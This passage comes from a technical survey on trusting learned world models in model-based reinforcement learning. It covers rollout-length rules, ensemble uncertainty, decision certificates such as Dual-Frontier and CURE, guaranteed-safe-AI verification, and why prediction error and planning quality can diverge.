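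$$\tilde\mu = \bar\mu + K(\hat{s} - \bar\mu), \qquad \tilde\sigma^2 = (1-K)\bar\sigma^2, \qquad K = \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2}$$

and Infoprop draws the simulated next state from this distribution.

Suppose the world's variance is 1 and the members' means have a variance of 3, so that $K = 1/4$. A sample 2 units above the mean moves the estimate up by 0.5 and leaves a variance of 0.75. Over many samples, the simulated states have a variance of 1, the same as the world's, whereas the older methods would give 4. If a robot's position is the sum of 100 such steps, its standard deviation is 10 with Infoprop and 20 without.

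The remaining variance also indicates how much model error obscures the real state. If all members agree, $K$ is 1 and the sample determines the real state exactly. Otherwise some uncertainty remains, which Infoprop measures as entropy, in bits. It ends a rollout if the entropy of a single step exceeds the 99th percentile of the values on real data, or if the running total exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile. A rollout can therefore reach 100 steps only if its average step is as certain as the best 1% of predictions on real data. Infoprop applies both limits to each state dimension separately.

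In a test on the hopper, MBPO's 11-step rollouts spread far beyond the real data, and MACURA's rollouts of up to ten steps stayed closer. Infoprop's rollouts ran for as many as 100 steps and still matched the real data well, at least in the one state dimension that Frauenknecht and colleagues plotted. Policies trained on Infoprop's rollouts did as well as MACURA's or better on several tasks. Infoprop's rollouts were on average substantially longer than MACURA's on every task except the four-legged robot, where their average length fell during training, perhaps because the model had overfitted its early data.

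On the humanoid, however, learning was unstable. The researchers think this was mainly because the learned values overfit, as with MACURA's strictest thresholds. So more accurate simulated data did not always produce a better policy.

Infoprop also assumes that the members' predictions are right on average and that they don't underestimate the world's noise. If all members make the same error, the ensemble appears certain and the error adds nothing to the running total. The noise assumption can also fail, as it did in the code Singh examined.

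### From simulated robots to a real one

In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) combine the two stopping rules into one framework, which ends a simulated trajectory when it reaches unfamiliar states or accumulates too much error. They report its use on the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that falls over unless its motors constantly correct its balance. The robot collected data while driving, a computing cluster retrained the ensemble and simulated many trajectories in it, and the improved policy went back to the robot for the next round. After 11 minutes of real driving, the policy raced substantially better than a conventional nonlinear model predictive controller.

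The trusted region can also be used to help keep an agent safe. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated trajectory that leaves the region counts as a failure, just like a crash. A learned filter replaces any action likely to lead to a crash or an exit from the region with the closest action that avoids both. According to Frauenknecht and colleagues, this reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with methods that only keep the expected number of failures below a set limit. The filter does not strictly guarantee safety, because it learns from sampled trajectories.

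They name models that work from camera images as an open problem. In these models, the attractor effect that Berger and colleagues described could keep a rollout going when it should stop.

### Weighting rollouts of different lengths

An agent doesn't have to choose one length. Suppose it wants to update the value of an action after observing the real reward $r$ and the real next state. It can simulate $i$ further steps, add up the predicted rewards $\hat{r}_j$, and use its stored value $\hat{Q}$ for whatever comes after:

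$$T_i = r + \sum_{j=1}^{i} \gamma^j \hat{r}_j + \gamma^{i+1}\hat{Q}(\hat{s}_i, a_i)$$

With $i = 0$, the target $T_i$ doesn't depend on the model. As $i$ increases, the target depends more on the model and less on the stored value. An earlier method, model-based value expansion, used a fixed trajectory length that had to be tuned for each task, with 10 steps for the half-cheetah but only 3 for the two-legged walker.

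*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion* (Buckman, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) instead averages the targets for all lengths up to a maximum. Its method, STEVE, trains four transition models, four reward models and four value functions. Each combination gives a target, so there are 64 for each length. STEVE weights each length by the inverse of the variance among its targets. If the variances are 4, 1 and 16 for zero, one and two simulated steps, the weights are 19%, 76% and 5%.

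On a chain of 100 states, with a model that jumped to a random state 10% of the time, the fixed-length method diverged, while STEVE learned the right values about twice as fast as a model-free learner. On the most complex simulated robots, only STEVE learned much within 5 million frames. An otherwise identical version that weighted every length equally improved quickly at first but then fell behind the model-free learner, though this comparison had only two runs per method.

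On most tasks, targets that used the model received about half the weight. On the humanoid, the hardest task, their share dropped almost immediately. Longer maximum rollouts still sped up learning there, so the model must have helped early on or through the small weight those targets still had.

STEVE's weakness is that its weights account for a target's variance but not its bias, the error that all the ensemble members share. Buckman and colleagues left bias out because they found no reliable way to estimate it. If all 64 combinations give the same wrong target, its variance is zero and it gets nearly all the weight.

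### Carrying a range of states forward

In *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024) study models too simple for their task, where shared error is the main problem. Like Abbas and colleagues, they use the spread of the model's predictions as the warning sign, but they measure the spread of the final learning target instead of the predicted states.

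The test task, Go-Right, is a hallway. The agent loses 1 point for each step to the right and can win a prize at the far end if it arrives when a status light is at full intensity. The light follows a fixed pattern, but predicting it requires the last two observations, and the model receives only one. Two more lights both turn on when the agent has won. The model predicts that each will turn on with a probability of one in three, independently of the other, so it predicts a win only one time in nine.

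Planning without checking uncertainty failed here even when the agent simulated only one step. MBPO succeeded with one-step rollouts, but it used models flexible enough to become accurate.

Talvitie and colleagues then compared several measures of uncertainty:

- **One-step variance**, Abbas and colleagues' measure, adds up the predicted variances of the state variables and reward along the rollout. It was too cautious. The status light is always uncertain but rarely matters, so the agent hardly used its model and did no better than Q-learning.
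- **Target variance** simulates 10 or 40 random rollouts and takes the variance of the resulting targets.
- **Target range** uses the same rollouts but takes the difference between the highest and lowest target.
- **Bounding-box inference** simulates no random rollouts. It keeps the lowest and highest possible value of each state variable, and at each step computes the limits for the next state and reward. It also keeps every action that could be the best one somewhere in the box. The uncertainty is the gap between the highest and lowest possible target.

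In each case, a target with uncertainty $u$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-u/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a setting tuned for each method.

The last three differ more clearly when the prize has ten lights instead of two. The task is the same, but the model now predicts a win with probability $1/3^{10}$, or one in 59,049. A target that is 10 with that probability and 0 otherwise has a variance of only 0.0017, although its range is still 10. Random sampling is also unlikely to find that range, because 40 rollouts have less than a 0.1% chance of including a win.

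| Model | Lights | Target variance | Target range | Bounding box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 2 | Better than Q-learning | Better | Better |
| Hand-written | 10 | Worse | Worse | Better |
| Learned regression trees | 2 | Better | Better | Better |
| Learned regression trees | 10 | Failed | Failed | Better |

With neural networks, the bounding box still beat Q-learning in both versions, but by less when there were ten lights. This is probably because each layer of a network receives limits that are already too wide and widens them further. The method also treats variables as if they could all reach their extremes at once, even when they can't. Limits that are too wide make the agent use its model less than it could, which slows learning somewhat but doesn't corrupt what it learns.

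Results were less clear on Acrobot, the swinging task on which Abbas and colleagues had tested small models. Planning without a check again did worse than Q-learning. With regression trees, one-step variance was clearly the best measure, and Talvitie and colleagues could not explain why. With small neural networks and an added irrelevant variable, the range-based measures did best. The bounding box consistently avoided failure but was often not the fastest. It also depends on learned limits for each prediction, which can be too narrow where the agent has little data.

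### Trust that depends on the horizon

A fixed length can still be hard to improve on when a planner replans from the real state after every action. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the planning horizon of such an agent without retraining its model. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, returns on three of the four tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the default of 6, and planning took three to five times as long.

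*Certified World Models* (2026) computes in advance how many steps a model can predict before its error exceeds a tolerance. In one test this limit was 82 steps, but the planner did best with a horizon of 41 steps and never succeeded with 164 or more. The computed limit was a useful starting point that needed no tuning, though it did not beat the best fixed horizon found by trial. *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) sets a similar limit using held-out data. If the model treats rotated scenes in exactly the same way, for example, a limit measured for one range of directions holds for all of them.

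In *Learning to Be Uncertain*, Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026) instead train the model itself to be less certain about the more distant future. They pretrain on videos that don't record the actions taken, so one starting frame can lead to many outcomes, and training a model to predict a single one makes little sense. Their ensemble predicts frames at randomly chosen distances into the future, and an added loss term encourages the predicted variance to grow with distance. After fine-tuning for control, the model significantly outperformed earlier methods on three sets of simulated tasks.

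Variance that grows with the horizon can still grow too slowly, as the disagreement did in Singh's tests. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends rechecking the model's confidence after every policy change and deciding in advance what the agent will do when confidence is low. The agent could, for example, shorten the rollout, use a cautious value estimate, request more data, switch to a backup policy or stop safely.

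## Can a single decision be certified before the agent acts on it?

The rules for stopping a rollout test whether a prediction is accurate enough to use. To choose between two options, though, a planner only needs to know whether the model's errors could change which one is better. If the delivery robot's model predicts returns of 8.0 and 3.0 for two routes, an error of 2 in each prediction can't reverse their order, but if it predicts 8.0 and 7.9, an error of 0.1 in each can reverse it. A certificate is a computed bound showing that a decision is good enough despite model error.

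### Staying where the error has a known limit

An early method certifies a whole planned trajectory. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, bound the model's error at a new state and action by starting from a nearby training point, where the error is known, and adding the most it could have grown in between. The growth depends on a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast a function can change: moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the output by at most $Ld$. If $f$ is the true transition function, $g$ the learned one, $z$ the new state and action, and $\bar{z}$ the training point, then

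$$\|f(z) - g(z)\| \le L\,\|z - \bar{z}\| + \|f(\bar{z}) - g(\bar{z})\|$$

Here $L$ applies to the error $f - g$, so it can be small even for a fast-moving robot if the model captures the fast motion. In one of the paper's examples, the largest training error is 0.116, $L$ is 0.192, and no point in the region is more than 0.363 from the data. The error anywhere in the region is then at most $\varepsilon = 0.116 + 0.192 \times 0.363 = 0.186$.

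The trusted region is everything within a fixed radius of a training point that the model predicts well. The planner is a version of the RRT that McConachie and colleagues used for ropes. It adds a motion only if the state and action lie at least $\varepsilon$ inside the region's edge, so the robot stays in the region even if the prediction is off by as much as $\varepsilon$.

These errors would still add up over a long plan, so the robot corrects its course at every step. It observes where it is and computes the action that, according to the model, leads to the next planned state. It then lands within $\varepsilon$ of that state, even after 1,000 steps. The planner checks in advance that the robot's motors can make these corrections and that no obstacle lies within $\varepsilon$ of the path.

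In simulation, a quadrotor following such plans never strayed more than about 0.01 from them, within the bound of 0.134. When the planner skipped the checks, the largest deviation in a run averaged 10.6. With obstacles added, 500 certified plans produced no collisions. On a robot arm with seven joints, the unchecked planner found plans about nine times faster than the certified one, and Knuth and colleagues suspect it did so by exploiting poor predictions outside the trusted region. In a simple two-dimensional test, removing the corrections raised the average maximum deviation from certified plans from 0.1 to 12.8.

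The weak point is $L$, which nobody can compute without knowing the true dynamics. Knuth and colleagues estimate it by drawing many batches of extra samples, finding the steepest change in each batch, and fitting a distribution to these maxima. The method needs three such constants. If each estimate is high enough with probability 97.5%, the guarantee holds with probability $0.975^3$, or about 93%. This figure is exact only for infinitely large batches.

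The method can't handle the delivery robot's door because two trips with the same starting state and action can end differently. The error can then change by a nonzero amount over zero distance, so no finite $L$ exists.

### Weighing the error against the gain

Knuth and colleagues certify that a plan is safe and reaches its goal, but not that it is better than another plan. Dual-Frontier, the rule that Zhu and colleagues propose, certifies a comparison. The agent has a reference behavior, such as taking the corridor, and the model suggests a change. The agent accepts the change only if

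$$S - B - \xi > 0$$

where $S$ is the predicted gain in return, $B$ is a bound on how far model error could distort that gain, and $\xi$ allows for the limited number of rollouts used to estimate it. With $S = 0.30$, $B = 0.15$ and $\xi = 0.05$, the margin is 0.10 and the agent makes the change. With $B = 0.40$ it keeps the reference behavior and collects real data to check the model. If $S$ is no larger than $\xi$, the agent can't tell whether the model predicts a gain at all, so it sets the suggestion aside.

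An agent can't certify a decision from the model's accuracy alone, as two examples show. In the first, two actions win a prize with probabilities 0.500 and 0.495, but the model gives the second a probability of 0.505. The model's largest error is only 0.01, yet it ranks the actions in the wrong order. Choosing the second action lowers the agent's expected winnings by just 0.5% of the prize. In the second example, the model always predicts that a light will be on when it is always off. The total variation between the predicted and real next states is 1, the largest possible. But the light affects nothing, so the model still predicts the right return for every policy.

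A model may therefore be accurate enough for one comparison but not for another. The model with the 0.01 error can't be used to tell which of the two nearly equal actions is better, but if a third action had a 75% chance of the prize, the model could safely rank it above both.

In a small world, $B$ can be calculated from the simulation lemma. The lemma bounds the error for one policy, and $B$ has to cover both the new policy and the reference policy, so it is twice that bound. If rewards are at most 1 and the transition error is 0.01, the predicted gain from a change must exceed 0.9 out of a possible 10 over 10 steps. Over 100 steps it must exceed 99 out of a possible 100, so almost no change passes.

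The agent can shrink $B$ by collecting data, but confirming a small gain takes a lot of it. If the shortcut's true gain over the corridor is 1.0, the 95% margin on its average return is small enough after 185 trips, the same number that Hoeffding's inequality gave for visit counts. If the gain were only 0.5, the robot would need 738 trips. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any test, the evidence needed grows with the inverse square of the true gain.

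Using the same evidence for many decisions reduces the number of samples needed. In one test, 664 samples covering every state and action were enough to check 200 later comparisons, while testing each comparison separately would have taken 350,400 samples. One set of samples can be reused because it bounds the error of the whole transition model, whatever the planner later proposes.

In simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, an agent that accepted every change with a positive predicted gain made a harmful choice in 5.1% of 11,520 cases. The certified rule reduced this to 0.3%. When the agent had little data, it sometimes accepted no changes under the strictest version of the certificate.

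### Why a failure does not show what went wrong

Zhu and colleagues prove that an agent's ordinary experience may not reveal whether the model or the planner caused a bad outcome, so waiting for a failure may not show which one to repair.

Suppose a robot can try to reach a charging dock by a ramp, a lift or a tunnel. Its model predicts that all three will fail. To save time, its planner compares only the ramp and the lift, and chooses the ramp if they tie. The ramp really is blocked, so the robot fails every day, although the tunnel would always work.

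If the lift works, the error comes from the model, because with an accurate model the planner would have chosen the lift. If the lift is also broken, the error comes from the planner, because it would not have considered the tunnel even with a perfect model. The robot's records are identical in both cases, because the robot tests only the model's predictions about the ramp, and those are all correct.

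The robot has to try the lift, because recording more days of the same behavior doesn't help. Zhu and colleagues show that any method relying on records of that behavior will, in the worst case, misattribute at least half of the lost return. In 400 pairs of small worlds built to pose this problem, trying the untested action raised the accuracy of assigning blame from 50%, no better than guessing, to 100%.

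An engineer who blames the model for a failure will collect more data, which is useless if the planner never evaluates the right option. Dual-Frontier tests only whether the evidence supports the next change and doesn't identify what caused past failures.

### Setting the bound from past errors

Sampling every state and action is impossible for a model that predicts images or text. Zhu and colleagues then set $B$ by split conformal calibration, the method that builds intervals from errors on held-out cases. Each case is a past suggestion whose true gain is known. Its score is the error in the predicted gain minus an uncertainty estimate $u$, such as ensemble disagreement. With $n$ cases and an allowed failure rate $\alpha$, one sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the score in position

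$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 past cases and $\alpha = 10\%$, $k$ is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 90th smallest past score only if it takes one of the ten highest places, which has a probability of 10%.

The bound $B$ for a new suggestion is its own $u$ plus that 90th score, or zero if the sum is negative. If the 90th score is 0.08 and $u$ is 0.12, $B$ is 0.20. A poor uncertainty estimate widens the bound but doesn't invalidate it, so the method can use a signal that ranks errors well but misestimates their size. The method also needs enough cases. With eight, the formula requires the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the bound is infinite.

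The guarantee limits harmful accepted changes as a share of all suggestions, so they can be a much larger share of the changes the agent accepts. If the limit is 5% and the agent accepts 100 of 1,000 suggestions, up to 50 of those 100 changes could be harmful without violating the guarantee. At this acceptance rate, ensuring that at most a tenth of accepted changes are harmful would require a limit of 1%.

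The accepted group is a particular concern because the rule favors large predicted gains, which are more likely to be overestimates because of the optimizer's curse.

The requirement that new cases come from the same source is also strict, because a case includes the model, the reference behavior and the way the planner found its suggestion. Retraining the model or searching more options can make old scores unrepresentative of new cases, as a shift in the actions did for Mittal and Gupta's robot arm.

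### Correcting a language model's tool calls

Zhu and colleagues tested the calibrated rule on language models that turn a user's request into calls to software tools. The agent wrote a call, then Qwen-AgentWorld, a language model trained to predict the results of actions, suggested a revision and predicted its effect. Each rule chose between the same two calls, the original and the revision. The table gives the average success rate on three benchmarks for two agents.

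| Rule for accepting the revision | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Always | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| If the world model is confident | 68.7% | 72.5% |
| If the estimated risk is low | 75.6% | 76.6% |
| If repeated predictions agree | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Dual-Frontier | 91.6% | 92.0% |

In the reported results, always trusting the world model made both agents worse, and Dual-Frontier did best on every benchmark. But these results conflict with the acceptance rates that Zhu and colleagues report. On the API-Bank benchmark, the confidence rule accepted 99.6% of the revisions for Llama, so its success rate could differ from that of always accepting by at most 0.4 percentage points, yet the reported difference is 22 points.

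Dual-Frontier's own result has the same problem. On the BFCL benchmark, always accepting succeeded on 22.5% of Llama's requests. Dual-Frontier kept the original call on 44.4% of the requests, so even if all of those calls were right, it could have succeeded on at most $22.5 + 44.4 = 66.9\%$. The reported figure is 78.1%, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong, and the size of the benefit is unclear. The tests in small worlds, where the true returns are known exactly, are better evidence for the rule.

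### Multiplying the error by the lack of support

A video world model may have been trained on thousands of clips and still have seen very few of the actions a planner is considering. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, build their certificate around this problem. Their method, CURE, compares the planner with each fixed action $b$ it could always take instead:

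$$\text{Cert}_b = (\hat{u}_\pi - \hat{u}_b) - \hat{\varepsilon}\,\|\hat{\alpha}_b - \hat{\alpha}_\pi\|$$

The first part is the predicted gain over $b$. The second is the model's typical error $\hat{\varepsilon}$ times a support term, which is the root-mean-square difference between the weights $\hat{\alpha}_\pi$ and $\hat{\alpha}_b$ over the training data. The weight $\hat{\alpha}_\pi$ is how often the planner takes an action divided by how often the policy that recorded the data took it, and $\hat{\alpha}_b$ is the same ratio for always taking $b$. CURE certifies the planner if $\text{Cert}_b$ is above $-\tau$ for every $b$, where $\tau$ is the loss the designer will tolerate.

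The product arises because the error in the predicted gain is the model's error times the difference in weights, averaged over the training data, and an average of products can't exceed the product of the two factors' root-mean-squares.

Suppose the planner always takes the same action. If that action makes up a share $p$ of the data and $b$ makes up a share $q$, the support term is $\sqrt{1/p + 1/q}$. Suppose also that the predicted gain is 0.30, the typical error is 0.1 and the tolerance is zero. If each action makes up half the data, the support term is 2 and the certificate is $0.30 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.10$, which passes. If the planner's action makes up only about 4% of the data and $b$ makes up the rest, the support term is about 5 and the certificate is about $0.30 - 0.1 \times 5 = -0.20$, which fails.

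The shortcut makes up 0.2% of the delivery robot's trips, so the support term is 22.4. Even this large multiplier doesn't protect the robot if $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is too low. Both recorded shortcut trips earned exactly the predicted 10, so the measured error there is zero. On the corridor it is 0.1. Kim and colleagues subtract the average error across actions, because an error shared by all actions can't change their ranking. That leaves an error of 0.05 for each route. The certificate is $2.0 - 0.05 \times 22.4$, or about 0.9, so the shortcut passes even though it really earns 4.9 less than the corridor.

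To guard against this, CURE's planner also favors actions that are common in the data, and the method flags actions whose weight exceeds a cap. But the example shows that CURE relies heavily on an error estimate that comes from the same sparse data.

### How well CURE's certificate separates good choices from bad

Kim and colleagues tested CURE on simulated physics, a simulated robot arm, and a tabletop task in which a robot pushes blocks, both in simulation and on real video. They scaled regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average. On the simulated tabletop task, certified decisions had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for uncertified ones. The realism of the generated video did not predict regret.

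Part of that gap comes from differences between datasets. Kim and colleagues trained models on data with low, partial and high support, meaning that 0.5%, 5% or 25% of the clips showed something other than the usual action. The certificate passed 4% of decisions at low support, 25% at partial and 37% at high, so most certified decisions came from models that were better to begin with. The rank correlation between certificate and regret was −0.67 over all decisions and −0.40 within a single trained model, which is weaker but still useful.

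When too little passes, CURE collects data on the actions that lack support. For each action, it computes how many clips are missing. If an action should make up at least 5% of 1,000 clips and appears in only 2, it lacks 48. The method then divides its budget in proportion to these shortfalls. Kim and colleagues compared this rule with others at low support, giving each 300 new clips:

| Source of the new clips | Regret after retraining |
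|---|---|
| No new clips | 0.73 |
| Actions that lack support (CURE) | 0.30 |
| All actions equally | 0.31 |
| The action the model ranks best | 0.34 |
| Situations where the model is most uncertain | 0.38 |
| The policy that recorded the original data | 0.38 |
| The planner's own choices | 0.41 |

Sampling all actions equally did almost as well as CURE here, because at low support nearly every action needed data. CURE's advantage was clearer when the budget had to cover datasets with different levels of support. It reached a regret of 0.13 with 600 clips, while dividing the clips evenly between the datasets took 900 to reach the same regret.

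Without new data, extra computation helped only where support was adequate. At partial support, scoring 128 candidate actions instead of 16 cut one model's regret from 0.39 to 0.18. At low support, scoring more candidates did not help, which may be because a wider search mostly finds more actions that the model overrates.

The closest competitor was an ensemble of ten world models that scored each action by a lower bound on its value. Averaged over four tasks, the results were:

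| Method | Low support | Partial support | High support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.693 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Ensemble lower bound | 0.428 | 0.236 | 0.127 |
| CURE | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.107 |

CURE did better with one model than the ensemble did with ten, but at partial and high support CURE averaged 16 rollouts per action and the ensemble averaged four. With four rollouts, CURE scored 0.192 at partial support and 0.121 at high support, where it was nearly equal to the ensemble. The two methods can be combined, since the ensemble changes how the planner scores actions and CURE mostly changes the model and its data.

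### What has to be true for each certificate

| Certificate | What it covers | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | A planned trajectory avoids obstacles and reaches its goal | The world is deterministic, the robot has at least as many controls as state variables, and the estimates of the constants are high enough |
| Dual-Frontier with full sampling | A change does not lower the expected return | There are few states and actions, the agent can sample all of them, and the world stays the same |
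| Dual-Frontier with calibration | Few of all suggestions are both accepted and harmful | New cases come from the same source as past ones, whose true gains are known |
| CURE | No fixed action beats the planner by more than the tolerance | The estimates of model error and support are accurate, and nothing unrecorded influenced both the logged actions and their outcomes |

CURE's last assumption can fail without any sign in the data. Suppose a human operator had sent the delivery robot down the shortcut only after hearing that the door was open. Every recorded trip would succeed, and recording more such trips would not show how often the door is shut.

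Dual-Frontier and CURE also certify averages. A change that raises the expected return may still make some outcomes worse, which is a serious limitation if one of them destroys the robot. Knuth and colleagues' certificate does cover every step of the plan, but only if its constants are right and the world is deterministic.

### Proofs that hold relative to a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose certifying much more powerful systems by combining three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that an auditor can check. They argue that testing alone can't provide this assurance, because testers may miss a failure and conditions may change after deployment. For example,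 a self-driving car might complete a million safe miles before human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around it.

The same change would undermine a world model fitted to the earlier traffic. The proof shows only that the system is safe in the modeled world, and Dalrymple and colleagues include this dependence on the model in their definition. They also require the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution.

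One ranking of world models runs from level 0, where there is no explicit model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, as are most learned models in robotics and games. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4, a proof connects it to the laws of physics. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because predicting whether a molecule is toxic, for example, also requires data about human cells.

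A simple rule shows how the guarantee weakens when the model may be wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is 37%, the same as the chance that the robot is still on the ledge after 100 steps. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, $\epsilon$ must be about one in 100,000. Few of the learned models tested so far have an error bound close to this.

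Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model this well. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

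The second reply is the least convincing. An AI system might predict the world well with a model that no human can audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability and accuracy may conflict when the model has to include human behavior. They propose describing a set of things people might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This removes the need to predict exactly what people will do, but if the set is broad enough to be safe, the verifier may be able to approve few useful actions.

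Work since 2024 has concentrated on narrower systems. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a research programme called Safeguarded AI. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme set out to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has a budget of £59 million and now aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical software and the physical systems it controls.

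*Algebraic World Model* (2026) provides models of 25 public games and proofs verified by the proof checker Lean. Games suit this approach because their rules are exact, but a proof about the model does not show that the model matches the game.

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) compares safety proofs with proofs in mathematics. Both need a sound verifier, a sound underlying theory and suitable definitions, but a safety proof also needs the deployed system to match the model that was proved safe. For an agent in the physical world, this match must cover more than the transition model. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that errors in observations, memory or the execution of an action can also cause unsafe decisions.

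If the door is always open in the delivery robot's model, a verifier could correctly prove that the shortcut always earns 10 in that model. The robot would still find the real door shut seven times in ten.

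## Does uncertainty point to the errors that matter for decisions?

A certificate compares a model's possible error with the gap between two options. Most uncertainty estimates are less specific. They measure uncertainty about the next state, which helps a planner only if it is high where an error would change the decision. Planning can also fail for reasons unrelated to prediction, and these estimates don't detect those failures.

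### How a more accurate model can plan worse

Here are two models' predictions for the delivery robot's routes:

| | Corridor | Shortcut | Mean squared error | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True expected return | 7.9 | 3.0 | | |
| Model A | 12.9 | 8.0 | 25 | Corridor |
| Model B | 5.4 | 5.5 | 6.25 | Shortcut |

Model A overestimates the value of both routes by 5, so the errors cancel when the planner compares them. Model B has a quarter of model A's squared error, but a planner using it chooses the shortcut, at a loss of 4.9 per trip.

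World models are trained for accuracy, but planning aims at reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They compared likelihood with reward across 1,000 models of the pole-balancing task Cartpole and 2,400 models of the half-cheetah. Models that assigned a higher likelihood to data from expert trajectories tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data from the whole state space.

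They then searched for a model that predicted well but led to poor plans. They started with a Cartpole model that gave a reward of 176 when used for planning, and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The search aimed to lower the reward, with a penalty for any loss of likelihood on held-out data. The resulting model gave a reward of only 98, yet its likelihood was slightly higher than the original's. This shows that such models exist close to good ones, but not that ordinary training often produces them.

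Lambert and colleagues also tried weighting transitions near the best trajectory more heavily in training. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports a later, more extreme result from three versions of LeWorldModel, a model that predicts compressed images. The two versions with the lowest one-step error did worse than random actions when planning toward distant goals. This result is harder to interpret because the versions also differed in how many past frames they received, which may explain the poor planning instead.

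### The part of an error that can change a choice

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, separate the harmful part of the error from the rest. A planner's choice stays the same if every predicted cost rises by the same amount, or if all of them are multiplied by the same positive number. So they look for the shift $b$ and the scale $a$ that bring the predicted costs $\hat{c}_k$ closest to the true costs $c_k$, and measure the largest error that remains:

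$$D = \inf_{a>0,\,b}\ \max_k \big|a\hat{c}_k + b - c_k\big|$$

The regret, measured in the same cost, is at most $2D$. The same formula works for returns. For model A, $D$ is zero because subtracting 5 makes both predictions exact. Model B has the routes in the wrong order, so the best fit shrinks the difference between them to almost nothing and predicts about 5.45 for both. $D$ is then 2.45, and the bound is 4.9, which equals the robot's regret.

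To test the idea, Lu and colleagues saved 128 of the planner's candidate plans in each test situation and ran every one in a simulator, so that all models could be compared on the same choices with known outcomes. Further training reduced prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method, but the choices improved by very different amounts. For example, squared error fell by 23% in both a block-pushing case and a cube-moving case, but training closed 57% of the gap to the best possible choice in the block-pushing case and only 8% in the cube-moving case. A normalized average version of $D$ fell by 19% in the block-pushing case and 3% in the cube-moving case. Across the 18 combinations, the reduction in $D$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in choices, compared with 0.61 for squared error.

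Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, found that the error all candidates share made up most of the squared error in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those, correcting only the error that differs between candidates improved the ranking more than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. Shared error can still affect the ranking, because these planners score a plan by its squared distance from the goal, and moving every predicted outcome in the same direction can bring some closer to the goal and others farther away. In a separate test with LeWorldModel, correcting the shared error worked better than correcting the differing error on two tasks.

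*Not All Errors Matter* shows the same effect for errors in different parts of the state. In a small grid world, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the 12 state variables, such as the position of a wandering object, have no effect on the task. Two models had total errors within 1% of each other, but planning succeeded 97% of the time with one and 37% with the other, because the second model's errors affected the agent, key and door. The planner was designed to ignore the irrelevant variables, which partly explains the size of the gap. Knowing which variables matter is the hard part in practice, and an attempt to estimate this from a learned model failed.

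### Value equivalence

If some errors don't matter, a designer can stop training the model to avoid them. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when a model is good enough for this purpose. Planning by value uses the Bellman update, which computes the value of a state from the next reward and the value $v$ of the next state:

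$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma v(s')\big]$$

The average is over the actions that policy $\pi$ chooses and the next states that follow. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every policy and value function in those sets.

A value-equivalent model can be completely wrong about what happens next. If an open door is worth 10 to the delivery robot and a shut one 0, the shortcut is worth 3.0. If standing in the mailroom is also worth 3.0, a model that predicts the shortcut always leads to the mailroom gives the shortcut the right value, even though the robot never ends up there. If the robot's next job is a delivery to the mailroom, the values change and the model becomes useless, because it still predicts that the shortcut leads there.

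Grimm and colleagues prove that requiring value equivalence for more policies and value functions can only rule models out. If it is required for all of them, only the true model is left. They also prove that a model fitted by maximum likelihood may fail to be value equivalent even when the model class contains one that is. This matters most for small models, which can't represent everything about the environment. In experiments on a grid of four rooms, a ball-catching game and Cartpole, models trained for value equivalence generally produced better policies than models trained for likelihood, especially when the models were small.

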